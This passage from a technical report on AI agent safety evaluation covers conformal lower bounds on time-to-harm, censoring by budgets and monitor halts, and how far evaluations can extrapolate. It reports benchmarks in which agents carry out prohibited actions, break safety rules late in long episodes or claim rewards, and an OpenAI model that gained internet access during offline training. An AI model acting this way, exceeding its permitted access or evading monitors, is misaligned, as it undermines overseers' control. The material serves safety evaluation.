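In a deployment of a million episodes, even a miss rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 harms before the bound. To certify an average of one such harm per million episodes, an evaluator would need at least 999,999 calibration episodes. These figures assume that the deployment resembles the evaluation.

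Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the probability that no bound fails in m independent new episodes is at least (1 − α)^m. If the harm times have a smooth distribution, the probability approaches this value as the calibration set grows. With 90% bounds, the formula gives 12% for 20 episodes. To be 90% sure that no bound fails in 1,000 episodes, an operator needs a miss rate of about 1 in 9,500.

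Coverage also doesn't depend on the severity of harm, so deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database each count as one miss. An evaluator can calibrate a separate bound for severe harms, but the permitted miss rate should then be much lower, which makes the limit of 1/(n + 1) harder to satisfy. If the damage in an episode can't exceed M dollars, the expected damage before the bound is at most αM per episode, but for many severe harms nobody can name a realistic M.

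### Checking coverage when harm times are censored

To check a bound, an evaluator only needs to know whether harm came before it. Each test episode can therefore stop at min(T, L(X)), when harm occurs or the bound is reached, whichever comes first. A bound of 120 steps needs test episodes of at most 120 steps, even if harm typically takes thousands. The test episodes must not come from the training or calibration sets.

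If some test episodes stop before their bound, the evaluator can still use the lower and upper limits that Candès and colleagues applied to the UK Biobank data:

P(min(T, C) ≥ L(X)) ≤ P(T ≥ L(X)) ≤ 1 − P(T < L(X), T ≤ C).

The gap between the two limits is the share of episodes that were censored before their bound. In the deletion example, every budget is at least 100 steps, so the two limits are equal for a 100-step bound, and the records show 97% coverage directly. The limits hold regardless of why episodes stop.

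Sesia and Svetnik used similar limits to check their lists on seven medical datasets. They called a result valid if both limits were on the right side of the target and dubious if the target lay between them. Depending on the survival model, 86% to 96% of their method's results were valid, compared with 54% to 71% for the uncalibrated models. Most of the other results were dubious rather than clearly wrong. Their method classified fewer patients as high or low risk, leaving out the uncertain ones.

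Strict targets require large tests, because even if none of 1,000 test episodes causes harm before its bound, a true miss rate of up to 0.3% remains plausible at 95% confidence. The evaluator should also count misses separately for each important type of task. In the example with routine and dangerous tasks, a test on 500 random episodes would show about 90% coverage overall, even though the bound would fail in all of the 50 or so dangerous ones.

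## Why the bound cannot reach beyond the longest evaluation

The maximum follow-up, τ, is the longest time the evaluator could have observed any calibration episode. In the deletion example, τ is 200 steps because no episode had a larger budget. An operator may want to run the agent for 1,000 steps, but these records cannot support a bound that high. The same limit applies to every calibration method described so far, and to any other method that assumes nothing about what happens after step 200.

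### Two worlds with the same records

The limit exists because two very different agents can leave the same records.

1. World A is the real one. The records show whether harm came before step τ and, if so, at which step. They contain nothing about later steps.
2. In world B, every episode with harm before τ goes exactly as in world A. Every other episode causes harm at step τ, just as observation ends.
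3. The records and the covariates of new episodes have the same distribution in both worlds, so any procedure reports the same bounds equally often.
4. In world B no harm time exceeds τ, so a bound above τ is always wrong. A procedure with coverage 1 − α can therefore report such a bound with probability at most α.
5. By step 3, the procedure also reports a bound above τ with probability at most α in world A, even if the agent there would never cause harm after τ.

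In symbols, P(L(X) > τ) ≤ α. This small allowance has no practical use. With an 8% harm rate before step 200 and a 90% target, an evaluator could pick about 2% of new episodes at random and give them a bound of a million steps. Average coverage would still be 90%, but the million-step bound would give no information about when harm occurs in those episodes.

The proof of Candès and colleagues' theorem about conditionally independent censoring also uses a second world that produces the same records. In that world the harm time depends on the censoring time, so an evaluator who randomises budgets can rule it out. Randomising budgets doesn't rule out World B, because its harm time, min(T, τ), depends only on the original harm time and a constant. Censoring therefore stays conditionally independent, and exact weights don't help.

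The limit can also differ between types of task. If coding episodes run for up to 200 steps and database episodes for up to 100, the same argument applies with a separate τ for each type, so a database task cannot get a meaningful bound above 100. Using the longer coding episodes to justify a higher bound would mean assuming that database tasks behave like coding tasks after step 100.

### More episodes do not raise the limit

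Small samples also keep bounds low, but running more episodes fixes that. With 500 long-budget episodes, the estimated 8% harm rate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. With 50,000, it would be 0.12 points. The evaluator would then know the risk before step 200 almost exactly, but would still have no evidence about the risk at step 300.

Precision also declines gradually below τ when few episodes have long budgets. If only ten of the 1,000 episodes had a budget of 200 steps, the standard error at step 200 would be 8.6 percentage points. Farina and colleagues prove a coverage guarantee for their plain weighted method that quantifies this loss. If the smallest chance of observing an episode long enough falls from one half to one tenth, the theorem's allowance for sampling error grows fivefold and its allowance for errors in the censoring model 25-fold.

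Candès and colleagues remark that with unlimited data the cutoff can keep rising until censoring no longer matters. That requires some episodes, however few, to run for arbitrarily long. If budgets have a hard ceiling, no episode is observed past it, no matter how large the sample is.

### Why rare harm makes the bounds flat

If a task's chance of harm before τ is below α, its ideal bound usually lies beyond τ, and the evaluator can report only τ. When harm is rare, this happens for almost every task.

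Suppose three types of task have a 0.1%, 1% and 9% chance of harm before step 200. With a 90% target, even a perfect model gives all three a bound of 200 steps, although harm before that step is 90 times as likely for the riskiest type as for the safest. Under the cutoff method, the model predicts 200 for every task, at least 90% of the calibration scores are zero, and the correction is zero.

The same thing can happen with language models. In the experiment on toxic completions by Davidov and colleagues, no bound from the full method could exceed 2,400 responses. If every response to a prompt is unsafe with the same probability, the ideal 90% bound reaches that limit once the probability falls to about 1 in 23,000. Prompts with unsafe rates of 1 in 23,000 and 1 in a million would therefore get the same bound.

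An operator can't use flat bounds to decide which tasks need supervision. A stricter target gives the task types different bounds again. At 99.5%, with harms spread evenly over the 200 steps, the ideal bounds for the three types are about 200, 100 and 11 steps. But a 99.5% target needs at least 199 calibration episodes that reach step 200, and many more for a stable result. The evaluator can also rank tasks by the model's predicted chance of harm before τ. The ranking has no guarantee, but the procedure for flagging low-risk tasks can limit errors in a list drawn from it.

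Here, a flat bound of 200 steps means that the records end at 200 steps, and the risk may rise or fall after that.

### What short evaluations miss

This limit matters more when more of the harm comes late. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents with tools in 35 simulated workplaces. A second model played the user, and in the attack scenarios it wrote each message in response to what the agent had just done, for instance by claiming a manager's approval after a refusal. The conversations lasted 14.7 turns on average. *BLINDSPOT* also ran the same scenarios with fewer turns allowed. For each of five agents, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out a prohibited action.

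| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

A four-turn evaluation would have found half of the risk for GPT-4o and about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.6, though the second figure is rough because it comes from rounded percentages.

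Asif and colleagues also plot the turn at which the unsafe action occurred in 16 runs. None had failed by turn 4, so an evaluation limited to four turns would have recorded all 16 as safe. Three had failed by turn 5, eight by turn 11 and 13 by turn 13, and the last failed at turn 19.

These 16 runs can't be typical of the benchmark, which contains more than 500 unsafe runs. In the table, about half of GPT-4o's failures appear with a four-turn limit. Either the 16 were unusually slow to fail, or the simulated user attacks sooner when it has fewer turns. If it attacks sooner, the harm time would depend on the limit, and a conformal bound from such runs would lose its guarantee. The 16 runs also give failure times only for agents that failed, so they don't give a hazard.

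Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) put 12 agents through 1,072 simulated tasks in the main evaluation of *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, under pressure from an automated adversary and with at most four turns each. For a paired comparison, they then ran 180 scenarios on five models twice, once with up to four turns and once with up to ten. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% (78) to 49.4% (89) with the longer limit (p = 0.035).

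Most of the increase came in scenarios about errors that build up over many steps, where the unsafe share rose from 22 of 35 to 28 of 35. In scenarios about gradual drift from the original goal, it stayed at 22 of 35. The researchers deliberately included extra scenarios of both kinds, so the overall six-point increase doesn't describe a typical mix of tasks.

The ten-turn runs were started afresh rather than continued from the four-turn runs, so chance accounts for some of the changes. The reported p-value is consistent with 17 scenarios going from safe to unsafe and 6 going the other way. If the ten-turn runs had continued the four-turn runs, no scenario could have gone from unsafe to safe.

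Jia and colleagues also traced 170 unsafe episodes back to the earliest unsafe decision, which came in the first two turns in 54.7% of the episodes. They take this to mean that more than half of the failures emerged before extended interaction. The main evaluation's four-turn limit exaggerates that share because it excludes failures that would have come later, such as at turn 7.

Late harm doesn't require an attacker. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied agents that break a safety rule given many turns earlier, although the user is benign. This happened at a rate of 11.5% with GPT-5.5. They also prove that a violation is almost certain in the long run if the hazard doesn't fade fast enough. If the hazard at each step t is at least a(t), the probability of no violation by step t is at most

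(1 − a(1)) × … × (1 − a(t)) ≤ exp(−(a(1) + … + a(t))),

which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. A hazard of 0.01/t has this property, although it falls at every step, while the hazards 0.01/t² add up to less than 0.02. No evaluation of finite length can show which kind of agent it is dealing with, because the answer depends entirely on the steps after τ.

### Extrapolating beyond the last observed step

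An evaluator who needs a number beyond τ has to assume something about the later hazard. A common choice is the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k is the shape. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. The curves in this table all give an 8% probability of harm by step 200.

| Hazard | Harm by step 400 | 90% bound | 80% bound |
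|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 11.1% | 319 steps | 1,432 steps |
| Constant (k = 1) | 15.4% | 253 steps | 535 steps |
| Rising (k = 2) | 28.4% | 225 steps | 327 steps |

The 90% bounds are fairly close together because they are not far beyond the data, but the 80% bounds differ by a factor of more than four.

The early records give some information about the shape. A Weibull curve through both observed points in the deletion example, 3% by step 100 and 8% by step 200, has a shape of about 1.45 and gives 20% by step 400. But the example has only 55 recorded harms, which are compatible with any shape from about 1 to 2. The prediction for step 400 therefore ranges from about 15% to 28%, even if the Weibull form is right. The form may also be wrong. If the agent's context window filled up at step 250, and the agent replaced its history with a summary that omitted the rule against deleting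 data, the hazard would jump, and the records from the first 200 steps would contain no sign of it.

A weaker assumption, that no episode becomes riskier as it goes on, is enough to give a useful limit. Under it, each task's probability of surviving 400 steps is at least the square of its probability of surviving 200. The average of squares is never below the square of the average, so overall survival to step 400 is at least 0.92², or 84.6%. The probability of harm by step 400 is therefore at most 15.4%, however much the tasks differ.

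The table of unsafe actions fits this pattern. Squaring the four-turn survival rates predicts that 21% of GPT-4o's runs, 42% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 58% of Mistral Large 3's would be unsafe within eight turns. The actual figures were 17%, 33% and 47%. In the 16 slow runs, by contrast, the same calculation from the first four turns would have predicted no failures. Extrapolation is dangerous mainly when risk rises within an episode, as it does in some episodes of the deletion example.

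### The dispute over whether agents' hazards rise or fall

Researchers have argued about whether the hazard of a related event, failure at a task, rises or falls over time. Their data come from METR, which measured how often AI agents complete tasks that take humans from seconds to hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard of failing is constant per minute of the time a human would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This would follow if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole. The model predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% length of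 15 minutes and a half-life of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Ord suggested that they may be better at correcting mistakes, but that mixing people of different ability could also produce this pattern. In a footnote, he warned that mixing easy and hard tasks could produce it in the results for AI agents too.

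Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found shape parameters below 1 for every model. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. He also pointed out that the data do little to constrain estimates at the extremes. The Weibull curve fits about as well as the log-logistic curve that METR uses, but its estimate of the task length for 99% success is one twentieth of the log-logistic estimate.

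Zhao's November 2026 proof that constant hazards can also produce such curves extends to other hazard shapes. With the right mix of task difficulties, a Weibull hazard of shape k within each task can produce METR's log-logistic curve of slope β whenever k is at least β. If β = 0.8, the hazard within tasks could fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply and still give exactly the same curve. A fitted shape below 1 therefore sets only a lower limit on the shape within tasks.

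Repeated runs of the same task add the missing information. In Zhao's model, a task of length t has success probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is its difficulty. Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which equals the probability that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), two successes at one hour are as likely as one success at two hours. The equivalent length for one success is about 1.4 hours if k is 2, and four hours if k is 0.5. An analyst can therefore estimate k from the distance between the curves for one success and two successes.

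Zhao applied this to the strongest models, those that succeed half the time on tasks that take humans at least 100 minutes. In METR's earlier data release, runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five such models. In the later release, they did for three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao used all pairs of runs in that release but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed a rising hazard.

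These results assume that runs in different batches are independent given the task, and that the mix of difficulties doesn't change with task length. A shape above 1 may also just mean that longer tasks are disproportionately harder for agents. To distinguish this from growing risk within a task, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths. Zhao's criticism of the earlier argument for falling hazards is convincing, but the evidence for rising hazards is still weak.

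Even a settled answer about task failure would not apply to harm, because an agent can fail by giving up, which harms nobody, or succeed by deleting files it was told to keep. In a subset of 224 episodes per model, Jia and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not even partly complete 46% of its tasks, while only 0.9% of its episodes were unsafe. The hazard of breaking a commitment also changes over time in different ways for different models. In the experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, some models mostly claimed the reward early, while others became more likely to claim it late in the run.

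### Longer runs or a shorter promise

The most reliable way to get a higher bound is to run some episodes for longer. The deletion example runs 1,000 episodes with an average budget of 150 steps, for a total of at most 150,000 steps. Within the same total, the evaluator could instead pick 375 tasks at random and run each for up to 400 steps. The 90% bound would then be about 225, 253 or 319 steps, depending on which of the three hazard curves in the table applies, and the evaluator would not need to know which one does. The standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets would be about 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.3 points for 500 episodes.

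With a fixed number of steps, a longer horizon means fewer episodes, but a strict target requires many. The table shows the longest horizon that 150,000 steps allow if every episode may run to the full horizon.

| Target coverage | Fewest episodes needed | Longest possible horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 16,666 steps |
| 99% | 99 | 1,515 steps |
| 99.9% | 999 | 150 steps |

In these extreme cases, a single early harm sets the bound for everyone. The evaluator also can't shorten the calendar time by running more episodes in parallel. A bound of six months of operation requires six months of observation, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

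Where longer runs are impossible, the evaluator can restrict the target to τ and report that at least 90% of episodes reach step 200 without harm. Some researchers instead report the restricted mean, which is the average of min(T, τ). It was 16.5 of 20 steps for Bogdanov and colleagues, and it is about 193 of 200 in the deletion example if harms are evenly spread within each hundred steps. The restricted mean requires no extrapolation, but it doesn't show how many episodes go wrong. For example, it would also be 193 if 3.5% of episodes caused harm at the start and the rest caused none. The probability of harm before τ is more useful for deciding whether to let the agent run. Neither figure includes harm that surfaces only after a task is finished.

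A restricted target is most useful if the operator also stops the agent after 200 steps and starts it afresh. If each new run begins like an evaluation episode, the probability that at least one of two successive runs causes harm is at most 8% + 8% = 16%, even if the runs are dependent. This argument fails if files, memories or half-finished work carry over, because the second run would then resemble steps 200 to 400 of a longer episode that nobody has evaluated.

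An operator who needs an estimate beyond the longest evaluation can state the assumption behind it as a limit on the hazard. If the hazard in the deletion example continued after step 200 at its average for steps 100 to 200, total harm would reach 10% at about step 240. If the hazard doubled at step 200, total harm would reach 10% at about step 220. These figures are useful for planning, but they should always appear with the assumed hazard, because the conformal guarantee doesn't cover them.

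## When episodes are halted because they look dangerous

Almost every method so far that improves on the naive bound assumes conditionally independent censoring, meaning that among episodes with the same covariates, the censoring time is independent of the harm time. A person or automated monitor that stops episodes because they look dangerous violates this assumption. Candès and colleagues leave this case, called informative censoring, to future research.

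In August 2026, OpenAI described a rule for reinforcement-learning runs and tool-using evaluations of its more capable models. When an automated monitor alerts staff to suspicious activity, they are expected to pause that activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The alert should reach staff within 30 minutes of detection, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Under a rule like this, the censoring time depends directly on how dangerous an episode looks.

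### How halts hide harm

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 similar episodes for up to 200 steps each, and 100 of them would cause harm before step 200 if nobody intervened. An overseer halts 80 of those 100 before the harm occurs, and also halts 50 harmless episodes. The records contain 20 harms, 130 halts and 850 episodes that reached step 200 safely. The estimated harm rate depends on how the evaluator treats the halted episodes.

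| Treatment of the 130 halted episodes | Estimated harm rate before step 200 |
|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Drop them | 20/870 = 2.3% |
| Count them as harmful | 150/1,000 = 15% |
| True rate if nobody had intervened | 100/1,000 = 10% |

Standard survival methods don't solve the problem. The Kaplan–Meier estimator removes each halted episode from the count at the moment of the halt, so it puts the share of episodes with harm before step 200 between 2% and 2.3%. Without supervision, the share would be 10%. An evaluator who permits a 5% miss rate would therefore accept 200 steps as a valid bound when it isn't.

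The error grows as the overseer gets better at catching harmful episodes. If it had caught 95 of the 100 harmful episodes, dropping the halted ones would give an estimate of 5/855, or 0.6%. Halts can also make the agent look more dangerous than it is. If the overseer had halted no harmful episodes and 130 harmless ones that were stuck in loops, the estimate would be 100/870, or 11.5%, and the bound would be too cautious.

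### Harm time with and without the overseer

The 2% figure is correct as the harm rate with the overseer in place. A halted episode then causes no harm, so for this rate a halt counts as an ending that prevents harm, as task completion can be, rather than as censoring. The figure applies to a deployment with the same overseer, using the same criteria and reacting just as fast.

The other quantity is the time until harm if nobody had intervened, which gives the 10% rate. It describes an agent that a customer runs overnight without supervision. An operator who relies on the 2% rate from a supervised evaluation and then removes the overseer will see five times as many harms as expected. An operator also needs this quantity to decide whether oversight is worth its cost. In the example, oversight prevents 80 harms per 1,000 episodes. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the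 computing cost of running the models it monitors.

Some safeguards change the harm time without ending the episode. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's next action, block it if it looks risky and ask the agent for another. For agents based on GLM-5.3-Flash, the guardrail raised a score for following safety rules in digital workflows from 64.4 to 74.5 out of 100, but the share of simulated household tasks completed with confirmed safety fell from 28% to 21%.

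When a guardrail blocks an action and the episode continues, nothing is censored, but the harm time is measured with the guardrail in place. After the first blocked action, the agent acts differently than it would have without the guardrail, so the rest of the record doesn't show when it would otherwise have caused harm.

### Why the records cannot test the assumption

If the halts in the example were independent of harm, about 3 of the 130 halted episodes would have gone on to cause harm. The true number is 80, and the records would look the same if it were 0 or all 130. Without further assumptions, the evaluator knows only that the harm rate without oversight lies between 2% and 15%. Running more episodes gives more precise estimates of these two limits but doesn't bring them closer together.

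Any such records are consistent with independence between harm and halting. Two independent random processes, one causing harm and the other causing halts, can reproduce the distribution of the records if, at each step, their hazards equal the shares of running episodes that cause harm and that the overseer halts. No test can therefore reject independence, even with unlimited data. The impossibility result of Shah and Peters applied to someone who could see both the harm time and the censoring time, but here the evaluator never sees both for the same episode.

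Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) describes a drug that doctors give only to patients in critical condition, without recording the condition. The treated patients will tend to die sooner than the whole population would if everyone took the drug, and the reason can't be found in the records. Evaluators of AI agents therefore need information from outside the records, either about how the overseer decides which episodes to halt or about what would have happened in the halted episodes.

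### Counting every halt as a harm

The most cautious remedy treats halts like the crashes discussed earlier. The evaluator calibrates a lower bound on min(T, H), where H is the time at which the overseer would halt the episode. This bound is also valid for T, the harm time without oversight.

Candès and colleagues propose this for medical studies in which patients drop out before the planned end. For agents, the assumption is that the planned limit is independent of the pair (T, H), given the covariates. The bound would remain valid even if an overseer could foresee every harm.

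The assumption fails if the planned limit is related to the halts or the harms, as when treatment improves during a medical study. An evaluator could cause a similar problem by lengthening the budgets in the week a new monitor takes over. An overseer who knows the budget might also let a suspicious episode run because only five steps remain. Both problems disappear if the evaluator draws every budget by the same random rule and hides the budgets from the overseer.

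This remedy lowers the bound. In the example, 150 episodes have a harm or a halt before step 200. The 90% bound is the 100th smallest of those times, which is about step 133 if they are evenly spread. If all the harm times were known, the bound would be close to step 200.

The loss depends on how often and how early the overseer stops an episode without good reason. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the timing. The study tested 16 language models as monitors on 1,139 simulated agent runs, all constructed to end in harm. Two language models labelled the turn with the first sign of risk and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm, and people checked the labels.

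On average, the monitors halted 46.6% of the runs before the first sign of risk and 0.4% too late. GPT-4o, the best monitor on timing, both halted the run between the two turns and correctly identified the risk in 40.7% of runs, compared with an average of 28.2%. All 16 models are older than the strongest current ones, which may have better timing.

Every run was built to end in harm, so these results don't show how often the monitors would halt harmless episodes. But a monitor that halts an episode before any sign of risk must be reacting to something innocuous, which could appear in harmless episodes too. With such a monitor, a bound on the time to harm or halt, whichever comes first, would mostly measure how readily the monitor halts episodes. If it halted more than a tenth of all episodes within the first five steps, the 90% bound could not exceed about five steps, however safe the agent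 was.

The same approach works for guardrails that block actions, if the evaluator treats the first blocked action as a halt. Until then, the episode is the same as an unguarded one, provided the agent doesn't know about the guardrail. Nobody has tested this argument on agents.

### Recording what the overseer saw

An evaluator can often do better by recording why the overseer stepped in. Sun and colleagues found that many monitors react to particular words, such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife", rather than to the developing situation. When they replaced such words with neutral ones, 115 of the runs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had halted too early were halted in the correct window instead. QwQ-32B had halted nearly as many runs too early, but the change corrected only 27 of them.

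If the word that triggers a halt is already in the task description, the halt depends only on the covariates, and ordinary censoring weights can correct for it. Correcting for halts that respond to what the agent does later requires the history-based weights of *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*. The method assumes that, among episodes still running, the chance of a halt at each step can depend on everything recorded so far, but not on the future or the harm time. It weights each fully observed episode by one over its probability of running that long without being halted, given its recorded history.

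In the example, suppose a monitor flagged 156 of the 1,000 episodes, of which 96 would have caused harm. For each flag the overseer rolled a die and halted the episode unless it came up six. That stopped 130 flagged episodes and left 26 running, 16 of which caused harm. Another 4 harms came from the 844 unflagged episodes. The flagged episodes that continued have a weight of 6 and the unflagged ones a weight of 1, so the estimated harm rate is

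(16 × 6 + 4 × 1) / (26 × 6 + 844 × 1) = 100/1,000 = 10%.

The totals are still 20 harms and 130 halts, but the records now include the flags, which are enough to recover the true rate.

This calculation assumes that the record contains everything that influenced the overseer, a condition that real oversight often fails to meet. If the overseer had stopped the flagged episodes that looked worst, for reasons nobody wrote down, the 26 that continued would be safer than the 130 that stopped, and the estimate would be too low.

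The other condition is that there must be some chance of observing the harm after every kind of history. OpenAI's rule fails this condition when staff can't resolve an alert, because they are expected to pause all such episodes. The flagged episodes that continue are those that staff have judged to be false alarms, so they can't represent the unresolved ones, however heavily they are weighted.

The result is also fragile when few episodes escape a halt, because the allowance for errors in the halting model in the method's coverage theorem grows with the inverse square of the smallest chance of escaping. If that chance is one in six, the allowance is 36 times as large as it would be without halts. The guarantee holds only in large samples, and it applies to episodes that are still free of harm at a decision time chosen in advance. Setting this time to zero gives a bound for new episodes at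 their start, and the histories then affect only the weights.

The history-aware method was tested in simulations and on two public datasets, none of which involved AI agents. In the simulations, methods that corrected for censoring with only baseline covariates could have biased coverage when later events affected both censoring and risk. The history-aware method kept coverage close to the target, with intervals up to 75% shorter. On the public datasets, it shortened the median interval for predictions at year five by 9% to 60%.

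### Letting halted episodes continue in a simulation

The evaluator can also find out what would have happened in halted episodes. When an episode is halted, the evaluation software copies the agent and its surroundings into a sealed simulation, where the episode continues without real consequences. If the evaluator does this for all 130 halted episodes, 80 harms appear and the halts no longer censor anything.

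If simulating every halted episode is impractical, the evaluator can continue a random sample of them. Continuing one in five gives 26 episodes, of which about 16 would cause harm. Each represents five halted episodes, so the estimate is again 20 + 16 × 5 = 100 harms. Sampling adds a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. The evaluator must choose the sample at random, because an overseer who continues only the episodes that seem safe brings back the original problem.

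This remedy assumes that the agent would behave in the simulation as it would have in the original environment. The agent may act differently if a simulated colleague never answers or a database lacks plausible contents, and it may become more careful if it notices the switch. Checking for such changes is a separate problem, which also arises when an agent moves from evaluation to deployment.

Safety is the more serious objection. The evaluator would be continuing exactly the episodes that a monitor flagged as dangerous, and the simulation may not be sealed even if everyone believes it is. Where that risk is unacceptable, it is better to use the bound on the time until harm or halt, whichever comes first.

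If the evaluation runs entirely in a safe simulation, the evaluator can let the monitor raise flags without halting episodes. The records then show when harm occurred and when the monitor would have intervened, as they do in *PASTABench*. The evaluator can use these times to calculate harm rates with and without oversight.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed, then used those failures to build new evaluations. Such tests can show how an agent behaves in difficult situations, but they don't give a harm rate unless the evaluator knows how often those situations occur.

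### Limiting the influence of hidden reasons

When halted episodes can't continue and the overseer's reasons are not on record, the evaluator can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strongly the halts would have to depend on hidden danger to overturn a conclusion. Jin and colleagues developed a conformal version for treatment effects, but only argument supports applying it to halted episodes.

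Their assumption has one parameter, Γ, which is at least 1. Among episodes with the same covariates, hidden factors can multiply or divide the odds of a halt by at most Γ, so they have no influence when Γ is 1. In the example, the overall odds of a halt are 130 to 870, or about 0.15, so Γ = 5 allows odds between 0.03 and 0.75.

Jin and colleagues prove that any outcome is then at most Γ times as common among the unobserved cases as among the observed ones with the same covariates. The harm rate is 2.3% among episodes the overseer didn't halt, so with Γ = 5 it is at most 11.5% among the halted ones, or at most 15 harms. Including the 20 recorded harms, the overall rate is at most 3.5%.

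For a conformal bound, the evaluator no longer knows the weight of each observed episode but can limit it. If e is the probability that an episode with given covariates escapes a halt, its weight lies between

1 + (1 − e)/(Γe) and 1 + Γ(1 − e)/e.

In the example, e is 0.87, so with Γ = 5 the weights range from 1.03 to 1.75. The procedure gives the highest weights to the worst scores and the lowest weights to the others, which yields the most cautious bound that the assumption allows. The coverage guarantee is exact if e is known and Γ is large enough, but approximate if the evaluator has to estimate e, as is usual when the overseer is human.

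*Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) independently developed an equivalent procedure. It models the dependence between selection and outcome directly, without a separate hidden factor. This suits halted episodes well, because halts may depend on the unseen harm time itself.

Jin and colleagues tested their procedure in simulations designed to be close to the worst case, with Γ up to 5. Coverage reached the target in every setting, while intervals that ignored the hidden factor fell below it. But Γ = 5 is far too small for the deletion-free example above, because the odds of a halt are 80 to 20 for harmful episodes, about 27 times the overall odds. With Γ = 5, the evaluator would report a harm rate of at most 3.5% when the true rate is 10%.

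This weakness is hard to avoid, because a good overseer's halts depend strongly on danger. For a perfect overseer, no finite Γ would be large enough. Values that seem generous in medicine can therefore be much too low for agents under competent supervision. Γ also has to account for timing. Even if halts are unrelated to danger, an episode with an early harm is more likely to be fully observed, because the overseer has less time to halt it.

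It is more useful to find the smallest Γ that would overturn the conclusion. In the example, the claim that at most 5% of episodes cause harm before step 200 fails once Γ exceeds about 10. A Γ that large means the overseer catches more than 60% of harmful episodes, since 30 caught and 20 missed would make 50 harms in 1,000 episodes, or 5%. An evaluator can judge whether that catch rate is plausible by testing the overseer on staged dangerous episodes, much as *PASTABench* does.

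Such a test also gives a way to correct the recorded harm rate. If the overseer catches at most a share s of the harmful episodes, the harm rate without oversight is at most the recorded rate divided by 1 − s. With 2% recorded and s = 0.8, the limit is 10%. Raising s to 0.9 doubles the limit to 20%, which is higher than the 15% from counting every halt as a harm. Staged episodes may also be easier to recognise than real ones, which would make s too high and the correction too cautious.

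A later test on unsupervised episodes would not directly show whether Γ was large enough. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) points out that an outcome outside the predicted range can be an ordinary miss or a sign that hidden factors were stronger than assumed. Only a miss rate clearly above the permitted rate over many episodes would suggest that the evaluator had set Γ too low.

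### A pause that stopped every run at once

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model gained limited internet access during a training task that was meant to run offline. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reported. The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

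The pause affected the records of different runs differently. The run that caused it was halted because of its own behaviour. If the evaluator defines harm as unauthorised internet access, the harm occurred before the halt, so its time was observed and is not censored. If harm means something worse that might have followed, the run is a clear case of informative censoring. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company decided not to resume training that model, so nobody will find out how the run would have continued.

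The other runs stopped because of an event outside them, so for these runs the pause resembles the end date of a medical study. If the start times were unrelated to risk, an evaluator could treat the pause as a planned limit and use the methods for known censoring times.

The argument is weaker if the runs shared the same gap in their network controls. Once the agent in one run has found the gap, other agents running the same model may be close to finding it too, and the pause would then have stopped them shortly before harm. The evaluator can still count the pause as a harm in every run it interrupted, but with so many runs stopped on one day, the bound could fall almost to the age of the youngest runs.

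Runs that resumed in October continued under stricter network controls. Joining their records from before and after the pause would mix two environments, so ending each episode at the pause is safer.

The incident also shows how much the harm time with oversight depends on reaction time. An automatic stop failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. An agent that takes one step a minute would take 150 steps in that time. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. But if staff first use the full 30 minutes to judge an alert, the same agent can still take about 30 steps before it stops.

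## Task completion and other events that end an episode first

Many episodes end because the agent finishes its task. If the agent then takes no further steps, no harm can follow, so an episode with no recorded harm has an infinite harm time T. Completion is then a competing event, meaning one that ends the episode and prevents harm from occurring in it. Such an episode is not censored, because censoring means that harm could still have occurred after observation stopped. An evaluator might confuse the two because halted or interrupted episodes can also have no recorded harm.

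### Two harm rates from the same records

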